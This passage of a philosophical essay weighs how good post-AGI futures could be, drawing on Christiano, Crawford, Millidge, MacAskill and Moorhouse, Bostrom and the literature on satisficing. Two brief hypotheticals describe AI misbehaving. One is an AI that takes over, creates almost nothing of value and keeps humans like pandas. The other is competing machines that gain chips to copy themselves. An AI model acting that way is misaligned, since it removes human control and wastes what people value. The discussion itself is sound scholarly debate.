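She can be more confident about some comparisons. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* recommends looking for decisions that are good under any plausible weighting of values, and accepts that some options will stay unranked. If better tugboats freed 10,000 units without making the contest any worse, and the descendants used them to cure diseases, that would be an improvement by nearly every standard.

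### Value that nobody set out to produce

Christiano describes two stories about why the future might be good. In one, people with altruistic values deliberately use their influence to make the world good. In the other, people whose lives matter morally want the best for themselves, bargain with each other, and so create a world that is good to live in. A baker who works to earn a living is an example of the second story. Nobody in her shop is trying to make the world better, but several lives go better because she likes the smell of the ovens and the gossip at the counter, and her customers like the bread.

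In the running example, the descendants spend 900 times as much on subsistence as on valued ends, so by-products could easily matter more than deliberate spending. Suppose the 900,000 units spent on subsistence support 10,000 working people, and each unit produces 0.1 units of value if their lives are good and $-0.1$ if they are bad.

| Working lives | Value as a by-product | Value on purpose | Total |
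|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90,000 | 1,000 | 91,000 |
| Neutral | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad | −90,000 | 1,000 | −89,000 |
| Nobody is conscious | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A judge who counts only deliberate spending will report 1,000 units in every row. That figure is far too low if the workers' lives are good and far too high if they are bad. If nobody is conscious, the 1,000 units go to music that nobody hears, so even the deliberate spending achieves nothing if all value depends on experience.

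If working lives were even slightly bad, losing about 0.0011 units of value for each unit of subsistence spending, they would cancel out everything the descendants achieve on purpose. If working lives were good, raising their value by a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.11 per unit, would add 9,000 units, nine times what all the deliberate spending achieves. Someone who expects most value to be a by-product should therefore care a great deal about ordinary institutions. Christiano mentions efficient markets, effective governments and helping people understand what really makes them happy. Someone who expects most value to come from altruism has more reason to change what future people want, or to increase the influence of people who share their values.

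### Could altruists with 1% of resources produce most of the value?

Christiano favours altruism. He suspects that people who set out to do good would produce most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. Suppose each unit does $a$ times as much good in altruists' hands as in anyone else's. The altruists' share of all value is then

$$\frac{0.01a}{0.01a + 0.99},$$

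which exceeds one half only if $a$ is greater than 99.

| Good done per unit by altruists, compared with others | Altruists' share of the value produced | Total value, compared with a world of altruists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 10.9% |
| 99 times | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 1.1% |

If altruists with 1% of resources produce most of the value, everyone else must be producing very little. The world then achieves less than 2% of what altruists could have achieved with all the resources, as the last column shows.

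Christiano argues that $a$ is at least 1 because, if selfishness did more good than altruism, altruists could just live selfishly. Getting from 1 to 99 takes more argument, and he gives two reasons to expect a large gap. First, he thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, but self-interested people are unlikely to create as many new people as they could, or to use resources efficiently for later generations. Second, self-interest gives nobody a reason to ensure that the next generation can be happy. Nearly all resources might support automation that experiences nothing, or minds that crave survival but feel no joy, and the self-interest of such minds wouldn't lead them to become happier. Christiano thinks this could be avoided only through coordination or if a law of nature made productive people happy, and he finds such a law implausible.

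The argument about population size is strong if value is linear and space is plentiful. A selfish owner might use a whole galaxy as a private park where an altruist would have supported trillions of people. The argument is much weaker on the average view or a view with a low ceiling, and it is also weaker if self-interested people live in large numbers anyway, as the 10,000 workers do. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the related claim that the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others, and concludes that it is not an adequate reason to think that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. Christiano needs a gap of only two orders of magnitude, but he doesn't show that it exists and describes his answer to this question as mostly vague hand-waving.

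He is more optimistic about how much altruism there will be. He expects patient people to gain influence, so he asks what people want for the long term, apart from their short-term interests. If they bargain successfully, he guesses that a mixture of humanity's long-term values would produce a future with perhaps a tenth of the value, as he judges it, of one shaped by his own values, and probably not as little as a thousandth.

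Part of Christiano's reason is that people seem to think about the far future in an unusually public-spirited way, even when nobody is holding them to account. This might be a bias, but he thinks a similar process produced his own altruistic values. Most people also say they want their preferences to improve with reflection, and dislike permanently fixing hasty ones. He often sympathizes with other people's hopes for the future, even when they differ a lot from his.

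Christiano thinks partial loyalties do less damage than one might fear. Few people want a large fraction of civilization's resources for themselves, and someone who wants her own nation to flourish wants something fairly close to what he wants, if nationality has no moral significance. This argument works for a patriot who is indifferent to foreigners, but not for one who wants to rule them. Christiano also admits that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals, whose hopes for the distant future may differ from other people's. His guess is therefore weak evidence about humanity as a whole, though people can disagree about many things and still want broadly similar futures.

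### Who will shape the future?

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) breaks Christiano's case into three premises and challenges them all. The premises are that people who care most about the long term will have outsized influence, that their values are close to Christiano's, and that a future they shape will therefore be good by his standard.

Some people who care about the distant future have terrible plans for it. Crawford's examples include Nazis and Maoists. To see how such fanatics might change the outcome, he borrows an equation from evolutionary game theory:

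$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}).$$

Here $x_i$ is a group's share of the population, $f_i$ is the rate at which its values spread, and $\bar{f}$ is the average rate. A group's share grows whenever its values spread faster than average. Suppose 1% of people share Christiano's values and care about the long term, while everyone else cares only about the short term. If the first group's values spread at a rate of 1.5 a year and everyone else's at 1, the first group makes up 60% of the population within ten years.

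Crawford then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8. Christiano's allies now peak at just over 20%, when his equation already puts the fanatics at about half the population. After fifteen years, the allies are down to about 5%. If value is linear and the fanatics produce none, that future is about a twentieth as valuable as an all-altruist one, which is still within the range Christiano considered. But if the fanatics do a tenth as much harm with each unit of resources as altruists would do good, the total is below zero. Crawford doesn't discuss the claim about 1% of resources, but it looks most vulnerable here, because a small group of altruists can't produce most of the value if the majority is producing harm.

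The model's outcome depends on how fast each group spreads, and Crawford doesn't claim to know those rates. He thinks it implausible that one fanatical group would always spread faster than Christiano's allies, and equally implausible that the allies would always spread faster than every fanatical group. In an appendix, he gives an example in which the allies outgrow the fanatics even though some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the allies. The fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and slow to 0.8 in between, while the allies spread steadily at 1.5. Impartial concern for others may also appeal to more people than fanaticism does, at least in peaceful and prosperous times. Crawford replies that fear and crisis have often helped fanatics recruit very quickly.

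A group's influence doesn't depend only on its size. Christiano's allies may reason better and be more willing to compromise, but fanatics may be more willing to seize power and silence their critics.

Crawford also doubts that caring about the long term brings influence. People who care about it may hesitate to do anything drastic, while people with short-term aims go ahead, because they know how much is at stake, how uncertain the effects of their actions are, and how likely they are to be wrong about what matters. His example is Donald Trump, whom he regards as mostly concerned with the short term, but whose decision to take the United States out of the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects. This is a good point about sudden or irreversible actions, but it is less convincing against Christiano's argument about patience, because a cautious person can still save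 and invest.

People with good values might fail even if they had sole control. They might build AI that doesn't share their values, or AI that shares them but carries out plans they would have rejected after more thought. A generation that permanently banned sphere-grinding, for example, might discover too late what it had lost. Crawford adds that there are many ways for the future to go badly and few for it to go well. He concludes that we should be deeply uncertain, not that the future will be bad. Christiano is more confident, but he wrote that he wouldn't be too surprised if the obstacles to selection for patience persisted indefinitely.

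### Does competition produce good values?

Christiano hopes that competition will leave good values intact. Millidge goes further and argues that competition creates them. His December 2025 talk is about a world with perhaps trillions of competing AI systems. A common fear is that competition in such a world would eliminate everything except the drive to expand.

Millidge points out that plankton already face very harsh competition, but no single species has replaced all the others. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for the rest, so species specialise. When one species becomes very common, others gain by adapting to counter it. He explains human values in a similar way. Kindness and love hold groups together, and groups beat individuals. Anger leads people to punish cheats. Envy helps stop anyone from becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Competing machines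 might develop similar values.

This depends on agents having roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, reliable ways to communicate, and long enough memories for a bad reputation to hurt. Their computing power must also be limited. Millidge thinks rules like "thou shalt not steal" are shortcuts for people who can't work out every consequence of a theft. Agents who could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them might still build something like a civilization, but they wouldn't have values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

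The sphere contest could be an example of the drift that Millidge expects from slack, since people under no pressure ended up devoting nearly all their surplus to round rocks. But *Studies On Slack* offers a reason to think that a mix of slack and competition works best. Animals with eyes beat animals without them, but the essay argues that relentless competition can prevent eyes from evolving. With no competition, a few animals might drift into having eyes, but eyes wouldn't spread. This argument is about which animals win, though, and a trait that helps an animal win isn't necessarily good.

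A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* thinks Millidge conflates two kinds of cooperation. Some people care about a friend for the friend's own sake. Others cooperate because it benefits them, whether they calculate the benefit each time or follow a habit that has benefited them in the past. The commenter argues that such habits are fragile. As a child, he learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and he stopped almost as soon as that no longer served him well. He considers neither the calculating nor the habitual cooperator a real friend, though the habitual one may take slightly longer to betray an ally.

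Human friendship is real, even though it evolved because it helped our ancestors survive. The critic accepts that such evolved drives are robust but doubts whether competition would produce them again in machines that can plan. Millidge partly agrees, since he expects values to disappear among agents with enough computing power. The critic thinks they would disappear with much less computing power, because even quite foolish people drop habits that stop being useful.

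The critic also compares Millidge's reasoning to an old mistake by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that a machine rewarded for compressing sensory data would do science and create art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, replied that the machine could earn far more reward by having other programs encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key. Similarly, friendship and play may help an agent compete, but other strategies may help more. For example, a machine that gains more computer chips could run more copies of itself instead of making friends.

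Others in the same discussion question whether any cooperation that emerged would be good for us. One suggests that evolution could have produced social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another notes that humans have cooperated mainly with others of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Millidge grants that cooperation among machines need not include humans or match what we think of as good.

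Cooperating machines might also have no experiences. One commenter compares them to corporations, which have identities and reputations and can make agreements. These traits are useful to people, but the commenter doesn't care about corporations for their own sake and thinks a world containing only corporations would be dead. Machines could likewise show what looks like trust, affection or play without feeling anything.

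Suppose machines that feel nothing took over the sphere contest. Their teams might keep promises, punish cheats and honour past champions. If they could have a standard of their own, they would deserve 100% by it. A judge today might have given the human contest 10.9%, but that score depended on people enjoying it. If she thinks all value requires experience, she would give the machines 0%.

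## How much a small share of resources can achieve

If the descendants spend 1% of their surplus well, it may be because one person in a hundred wants to do good, or because everyone does, but only a little. If value is linear in resources, the grade is 1% either way. But people who care about different things can trade, and people who share a weak wish to do good can pool their resources, so either population might be able to do much better.

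In earlier work, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that few futures come close to the best one. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), they ask whether people might still reach one that does, either because nearly everyone comes to aim at it or because a minority does and makes deals with the rest.

### Would most people come to aim at the good?

The first route requires most people with power to work out what makes a future good and then want to bring it about. A surprising number of early readers expected this to happen, and thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of doing so.

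MacAskill and Moorhouse are doubtful. People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both vote to fund a hospital. With far better technology, the first might want to create minds that feel constant bliss but have hardly any preferences, and the second would think those minds had poor lives.

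Further reflection could also make people's moral views diverge. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres are still close together, but after 100 miles they may not be. If moral views wander at random, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart on average. This model doesn't apply if good arguments pull people towards the same views, and whether they do is the point in dispute.

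Past moral progress is weak evidence too. Much of it happened because people who were treated badly protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do that. Future engineers might even design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain.

Greater wealth might make people more generous. Suppose someone gets $100 \ln x$ units of satisfaction from spending $x$ on herself, and one unit from each unit she spends on others. She will spend 100 on herself and give away the rest, so with a million units she gives away 99.99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that selfish wants may never run out, since someone might collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to herself. They estimate that billionaires own about \$16 trillion, which would earn \$800 billion a year at 5%, and give away around \$50 billion, or 6% of that income. But they add in a footnote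 that billionaires reinvest most of their income, so giving may be 20–50% of what they spend. The 6% figure is therefore much weaker evidence that the very rich are ungenerous, especially if some of them are saving to give later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there is a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks, it may be so strange that people avoid learning it, or don't care once they do. If there isn't, nothing would lead different people to the same precise view. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experience is best and what kind of brain or computer produces it with the fewest resources. The second half of the dilemma depends on the claim that few experiences are nearly as good as the best, because rough agreement would be enough if many were. Some readers objected that, after reflection, they would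 want other people to get what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a six-year-old's confidence that he and his classmate will be best friends forever.

### Trading with people who want different things

They have more hope for a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, who would devote most of their resources to the good and bargain with everyone else. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its example, Victoria cares most about animals, and Paul cares about poverty but not about animals. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and both think the world is better for it.

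The gains can be much larger when two groups want entirely different resources, for example when one cares only about distant resources and the other only about nearby ones.

| | A holds | B holds | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start | Half of both | Half of both | 50% | 50% |
| After trade | Everything distant | Everything nearby | 100% | 100% |
| Unequal start | 1% of both | 99% of both | 1% | 99% |
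| After trade | Everything distant | Everything nearby | 100% | 100% |

With an equal start, each group gives up only what it has no use for, and both go from 50% to 100% of what they want. With an unequal start, A trades its 1% of the nearby resources for the other 99% of the distant ones. B could hold out for more, but A has nothing else that B wants, and B gains nothing by keeping distant galaxies. Still, Ord warns that bad bargaining can lose a considerable part of the possible gains.

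MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine something similar on a cosmic scale. People who would be content with a common-sense utopia take the Milky Way, and total utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, the utilitarians give up one part in 20 billion. Groups could also trade because one is more patient than another, or more willing to gamble on a galaxy that aliens may already occupy.

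### When both groups want the same resources

Now suppose that A and B both want every galaxy, that both value galaxies linearly, and that each considers the other's projects worthless. Any galaxy that passes from B to A is a gain for A and an equal loss for B, so they have nothing to trade. Each keeps the share it started with, whether that is 50% or 1%.

Two groups with different values can do better than splitting resources only if they find a use that both value. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might create a society that is both blissful and wise. If the compromise were perfect, two equal groups would each go from 50% to 100% of what they could achieve with all the resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) treats this doubling as the limit for two such groups.

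A small group could multiply its share by more than two, but only with a very good compromise. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, A owns one, and a compromise galaxy is 90% as good for each group as one devoted entirely to its own aims. A gives its galaxy to B, and in return B turns ten galaxies over to the compromise. B now has 90 galaxies run its own way and ten at 90%, which together are worth 99 to it, exactly what it had before. A has gone from 1 to 9. If the compromise is worth a fraction $h$ to each side, the most A can get, until B has no more galaxies to convert, is

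$$\frac{h}{1-h}$$

times what it started with. At 60% that is only 1.5 times, and at 50% there is no gain at all.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people with linear values will often find good compromises, because each side's ideal use of resources is likely to be very specific. Similar values can even make compromise harder. For example, if Annie and Bob both care about worship but pray to different gods, no single act of worship will satisfy both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

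How much a small share of resources can achieve therefore depends heavily on how many people have linear wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that if one person in $N$ has the right altruistic values, then about 10 in $N$ of the people with roughly linear wants do. For example, suppose 1% of people have the right values, 9% want galaxies for other reasons and 90% are happy with a good life near home. The 90% trade away their distant galaxies, the other two groups divide them in proportion to their numbers, and the 1% end up with a tenth of them. But very rich people may satisfy all their ordinary wants and start collecting galaxies too. If everyone does, the 1% get only 1% of the galaxies. This is a reason to bargain early, while most people would still settle for something modest.

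### A weak motive that everyone shares

Forethought also considers a million people who each own a galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with copies of herself or with a flourishing civilization that everyone values. Each owner values a galaxy of her own copies 1,000 times as much as a flourishing one, and doesn't care about anyone else's copies.

If each owner acts alone, she makes copies and gets 1,000 units of what she wants. If they all agree to create flourishing civilizations instead, each gets a million. Every galaxy then goes to something good, even though each owner's generous motive is only a thousandth as strong as her selfish one. If there were fewer than 1,000 owners, they would each get more by making copies.

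However, each owner has an incentive to break the agreement. If everyone else keeps it and she makes copies anyway, she gets $999{,}999 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}999$ units, slightly more than she would by cooperating. Forethought thinks taxes are the most proven solution, and found voluntary contracts surprisingly hard to design. An owner might even alter her own mind so that she no longer values flourishing civilizations and has no reason to contribute to them.

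Forethought mentions a stranger solution, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, which might give even a lone dictator a reason to be generous. In a vast universe, there may be many agents who reason as she does but whom she can never affect. If she creates a flourishing civilization, that is evidence that they do too. This gives her a reason only if she treats her own choices as evidence about distant agents and cares what those agents do.

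Agreement also won't help if people spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each kind of good, as much of today's behaviour suggests they do, because they won't spend more on flourishing when it becomes cheaper. Many people may also want the same worthless thing. For example, a million people who slightly prefer rounder asteroids could agree to grind down every asteroid they own.

### Threats, bans and concentrated power

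Bargaining also makes threats possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she uses those resources for things he thinks worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Bob would have preferred a world without Alice to either outcome.

Even a few threats, if carried out, could do enormous damage. If 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats and the rest go to good ends, the future is worth 98% of the maximum when harms and goods count equally. If a unit of harm counts 100 times as much as a unit of good, the future's value falls to $99 - 100 = -1\%$ of the maximum. Laws against blackmail exist, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that groups with different values could agree on a law that stopped all such threats. They say they haven't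 looked into the subject much, so the size of this danger is largely unknown.

Ord describes a milder problem, in which someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Paul also can't be sure whether Victoria would have given the money anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable and very cheap to negotiate. Such a contract could guarantee that Victoria pays, but Paul still wouldn't know what she would have done without it.

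Concentrating power makes it less likely that anyone in power has the right values. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a summary of the essay, explained why this matters, and MacAskill confirmed that he had this argument in mind. Suppose 1% of people have the right values, and trade lets a group with 1% of the power achieve 10% of the possible value. If everyone shares power equally, the future achieves 10% of the possible value. If one person chosen at random rules the world, there is a 1% chance that she has the right values and achieves all the possible value, so the expected value is only 1%, assuming that other rulers achieve nothing. Without trade, the expected value would be 1% in both cases. The reader added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average, which makes dictatorship look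 even worse.

Sharing power widely isn't enough if the majority can ban what a minority values most. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelics, which a hedonist might consider some of the best goods money can buy.

### When 1% is enough

Whether 1% of the surplus is enough depends on whether that is the share before or after trade. People with good values who start with 1% may end up directing most of the surplus, but only if others want different things, contracts hold and they are protected from threats. Shulman's happiness-loving Eudaimonians, for example, would have little to offer the Locusts, who want every galaxy they can reach.

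But the descendants' 1,000 units are what they spent on valued ends after any trades, so trade can't make that figure look better. Only a value function that flattens early can, such as the bounded one that gave them 99%. Christiano claims that altruists with 1% of resources might produce most of the value, but most of the value in a world can still be a tiny part of what was possible.

### MacAskill's estimates

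*Convergence and Compromise* reports that MacAskill, in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade then raised his estimate to nearly 10%. After studying them in more depth, he lowered it slightly, to 5–10%. His main reason for optimism is that a well-meaning minority could make deals. His reasons for not going higher include linear wants, threats and concentrated power.

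MacAskill calls the latest figure "my own best guess", and it should be treated as one, because it doesn't come from a model or a survey and there is no record of past civilizations to check it against. A few arguments raised it more than fivefold, so a few more could change it greatly again. He also says that he sets aside the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering when he expresses confidence in a figure comfortably above 1%. That is a large omission, because if one surviving future in twenty were as bad as the best is good, and the rest averaged 7.5%, the overall average would be about 2%.

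An expected value of 7% could mean that a typical future achieves 7%, or that there is a 7% chance of a near-perfect future and a 93% chance of one worth almost nothing. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), Shulman argues that promising worlds, where wealth and better bargaining reliably lead people to the right answers, deserve more attention than fragile ones. In a promising world, preventing a single disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, could save nearly all the value, while in a fragile world fixing one thing achieves little because many others will still go wrong. MacAskill agrees when the hope rests on people coming to see what is best, but he thinks fragile worlds may still be worth working on if there are five things to get right rather than a hundred, since someone might fix the last one.

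## When an outcome that falls short of the best is acceptable

An outcome can fall short of the best in different ways. A town council inherits enough money for a park, a library and a swimming pool, but it builds only the park, which everyone loves, and burns the rest of the money. A firefighter carries three people out of a burning house but leaves seven inside because going back for them would kill her. A couple who could have booked the best beach on the coast book the second-best and have a lovely week.

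Each of the three outcomes is worse than an available alternative. The park and the holiday are still good in themselves, while the fire is terrible. Yet most people would accept what the firefighter and the couple did, and would be furious with the council. So we can't infer from an outcome being worse than an alternative whether it is good, meaning it contains more good than bad, or whether it is acceptable, meaning people who could have had something better did nothing wrong in settling for it.

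Moral theories that judge acts by their consequences differ in what they require. Maximizing views require people to bring about the best outcome they can, satisficing views require only an outcome that is good enough, and scalar views require nothing and only rank acts as better or worse. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell argues that the core insights of the three views don't conflict. Someone can judge that the descendants' future is good but far worse than the best one they could have achieved, and still be undecided about whether it was permissible for them to settle for it.

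### Astronomical waste

The strict position starts from the size of the loss. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people could have lived on energy that stars are now pouring into empty space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about $10^{13}$ stars. A computer built around one star might perform $10^{42}$ operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps $10^{17}$. The supercluster could therefore run

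$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

human minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster costs about $10^{38}$ lives, or roughly $10^{29}$ every second. A reader who doubts that computers can have minds can suppose that each star supports 10 billion biological people, and the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about whether settlement happens at all than about when, even though these figures seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions are unlikely to delay settlement by more than decades. If the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, a 1% chance of losing all of it is as bad, in expectation, as a delay of 10 million years.

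By the same arithmetic, a century's delay loses $10^{38}$ lives, vastly more than the number of people who have ever lived, but that is only one ten-millionth of the achievable total.

Non-utilitarians can also accept that the loss is enormous. Bostrom thinks the argument works for anyone who values relationships, noble character or beauty, as long as they don't count one person's good for less because many others are also doing well, or count later goods for less than earlier ones. Even people who value diversity, which may grow slowly as population rises, can reach a similar conclusion if some other important part of the good keeps adding up.

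People who hold person-affecting views have less reason to agree, because they think our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, so it is no loss if other possible people never live. Extinction would still have taken about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people alive in 2003, a loss Bostrom considers comparable in scale to world poverty and disease. He adds that some people alive now might survive long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, and he doubts that anyone can responsibly put the chance below 1%. If their lives could keep getting better with more resources, a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh safety against speed, because people who die of old age before the galaxy is settled would miss those benefits.

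Even a loss of $10^{38}$ lives makes the lesser outcome unacceptable only if people must always do the best they can. Utilitarians usually believe that, but most other people don't, including many who would agree that the lost lives matter.

### Surviving and still losing almost everything

According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use that phrase for the value lost when expansion fails or is flawed, although Bostrom's paper was about the value lost through delay. The change matters because a civilization can settle every star without delay and still use them poorly.

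Bostrom's concept of existential risk covers such cases. It includes any risk that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. People can survive the second kind. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the examples of a totalitarian regime that never falls, and of an AI that takes over, creates almost nothing of value, and keeps some humans alive much as we keep giant pandas.

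The survivors in these examples are badly off or very few, but the definition doesn't require that. Its second half only compares what happens with what could have happened. If the descendants' spending habits were permanent and value were linear, they would have lost 99% of what they could have achieved. Their future would then be a strong candidate for an existential catastrophe, even though it would contain 200 times as much value as their ancestors' world.

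### Good enough

Lenient views deny that people must always do their best. Michael Slote defended satisficing in the 1980s, and Hurka (2014) points out in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* that Slote's writings combine two ideas. Absolute-level satisficing counts an outcome as good enough if it is above some fixed level, while comparative satisficing requires it to be reasonably close to the best the agent could have brought about.

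An absolute test, which requires a fixed level of value, can conflict with a comparative test, which requires an outcome reasonably close to the best possible. Suppose the fixed level is 500 units of value, and "reasonably close" means at least half. The descendants produced 1,000 units out of a possible 100,000, so they pass only the absolute test. Their ancestors produced 5 out of a possible 10, so they pass only the comparative test. When people can't reach the fixed level, absolute-level satisficing requires them to do everything they can. The ancestors were therefore required to produce all 10 units, while the descendants were required to produce only 500, which is 0.5% of what they could have achieved.

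Hurka thinks the absolute version is attractive when the good is happiness. In an example from Slote, you have had a nice lunch and would enjoy a free chocolate bar that is available nearby. You hardly seem to act wrongly by staying in your chair, and neither does a passer-by who doesn't fetch it for you. She would have to help if you were miserable, but nobody has a duty to make contented people ecstatic. The comparative version is implausible here, because it lets someone who could cure all of a person's pain without any sacrifice cure only a reasonable percentage of it.

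Satisficing seems less plausible for achievement than for happiness. A Bach or an Einstein could pass any ordinary threshold with very little work, and Hurka finds it implausible that their duty to develop their talents would end there. He notes that our language reflects this difference: people sing "Don't worry, be happy" without asking anyone to be as happy as possible, but the Olympic motto is "Faster, Higher, Stronger". He claims only that intuition on balance favours satisficing for happiness and maximizing for achievement, since either principle is logically compatible with either kind of good.

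If he is right, the descendants could settle for being happy but not for making mediocre music. But both of his arguments concern people who already exist. A contented person doesn't need a chocolate bar, but a contented civilization may still have a reason to create another civilization just as happy. Someone who wants to argue against Bostrom with a happiness threshold also has to argue that people who never live have no claim to reach it.

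### When the better outcome costs nothing

Satisficing seems reasonable in the chocolate bar example partly because so little is at stake. The council's bonfire is harder to defend. If a park is good enough, a simple satisficing view allows the council to burn the rest of the money, even though keeping it would have cost nothing.

Such a view can permit people to prevent good things from happening. Suppose a machine is about to vaccinate 100 children, and vaccinating 60 would be good enough. A bystander who switches the machine off after the 60th child has still brought about a good enough outcome, so her act is permissible on this view. In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell (2019) calls the danger of condoning such acts perhaps the greatest problem for satisficing consequentialism.

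An obvious reply is that people may settle for less only when doing better would require a large sacrifice. *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, a reply to the philosopher Tim Mulgan, observes that our intuitions about what morality requires become less clear once a better outcome demands an appreciable sacrifice, and that beyond some point we tend to think morality asks for nothing more. This excuses the firefighter but not the council. The paper also proposes a necessary condition for an outcome to be good enough, but concedes that a sufficient condition would be welcome too. Without one, we can rule out some outcomes but can't show that any particular outcome is good enough.

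Chappell's theory treats the sacrifice as an effort of willpower. According to Slater's *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, the theory limits how much effort a situation can require of someone, and she must do at least as much good as she could with that much effort. Suppose the limit is a moderate effort, and a volunteer could help 100 people with a heroic effort, or either 80 or 60 with a moderate one. She may decline to make the heroic effort, but she can't choose to help 60 when helping 80 is no harder. The bystander at the vaccination machine has no defence, because leaving it alone takes no effort. Chappell also uses a separate theory of blameworthiness to set the line for "good enough", so that it isn't arbitrary.

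Slater still rejects the view. One worry is that effort varies in ways that seem to have little to do with what people owe each other. A miser may need a lot of willpower to part with a coin, but it would be odd if this reduced how much he was obliged to give.

Still, it seems right that people should choose the better of two outcomes when both take the same effort, and this applies to the descendants. Those who love grinding asteroids into spheres might find it very hard to give up their contest. But if better tugboats would free thousands of units for medicine without spoiling the contest, hardly anyone would need willpower to accept them. An effort-based view might therefore excuse the descendants for continuing the contest but not for keeping the old tugboats.

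### A utopia that misses most of what was possible

Nobody would want to defend the council, but a much more appealing future raises the same question. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's "common-sense utopia", 100 billion people are alive at any time, and all of them are extremely happy. They can live on Earth or beyond it, choose among many cultures, and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

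Moorhouse and MacAskill describe an easygoing liberal view, which cares mainly that people can live as they want. Someone with this view would think this future at least half as good as the best feasible one. On a linear view, by contrast, a civilization that uses one star out of $10^{22}$ achieves almost nothing of what it could have achieved.

The first reaction gets some support from gambles like the one that makes linear views seem fanatical. On a common-sense view, we shouldn't swap the utopia for a 0.1% chance of any better future and a 99.9% chance of extinction, and Forethought takes this as a sign that the utopia is highly valuable. But refusing the swap shows only that the utopia is worth more than 0.1% as much as the best future, so someone could refuse it and still think that the utopia loses 99% of the value that was possible.

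The utopia as described could also have hidden flaws. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that its people own vast numbers of digital minds, as we own software. These minds might not suffer, but they might be much worse off than they could have been, and owning them might be wrong even if they enjoy their work. Giving them full voting rights could also go wrong, because they might multiply until they outvoted everyone else. On a view that gives special importance to human values, nearly everything of value would then be lost. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left as a nature preserve, which other people would see as a colossal waste.

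Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a psychological reason to distrust the feeling that a utopia like this is nearly perfect. People often think that one more promotion or a bigger house would make their lives almost as good as possible, then get it and find new things to want. An attractive society just out of reach may produce the same illusion. This explains how the intuition could be mistaken, but it isn't strong evidence against the intuition, since a person who keeps wanting more may still have been right that her life was already close to the best she could have.

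Whether the utopia is acceptable seems to depend on why it falls short. Nobody in it has a complaint if the reason is that distant galaxies are empty, but somebody may well have one if the reason is that 100 billion happy people own a trillion digital servants. A happiness threshold can't explain this difference when the servants are happy too, so giving everyone enough happiness isn't sufficient to make a future acceptable.

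It also matters whether the people in the utopia can change their minds. Suppose they stay at home for 10,000 years while they work out what to do with the galaxies. If they have a billion years available, they lose one hundred-thousandth of the total by waiting, and even someone who holds the strict position should accept that loss if it makes the final decision noticeably wiser. But if they swear never to leave and build machines to enforce the oath, then on a linear view they have permanently and drastically curtailed their potential, which would make their happy world an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

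Moorhouse has since warned against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one would be barren, or at best neutral. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible, but its joy, freedom and discovery would still be real. Suppose the best future had 10 billion happy people around every star in the Virgo Supercluster, or $10^{23}$ in all. A future with a hundred-thousandth as many would have $10^{18}$, more than a hundred million times today's population.

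### From strong utopia to strong dystopia

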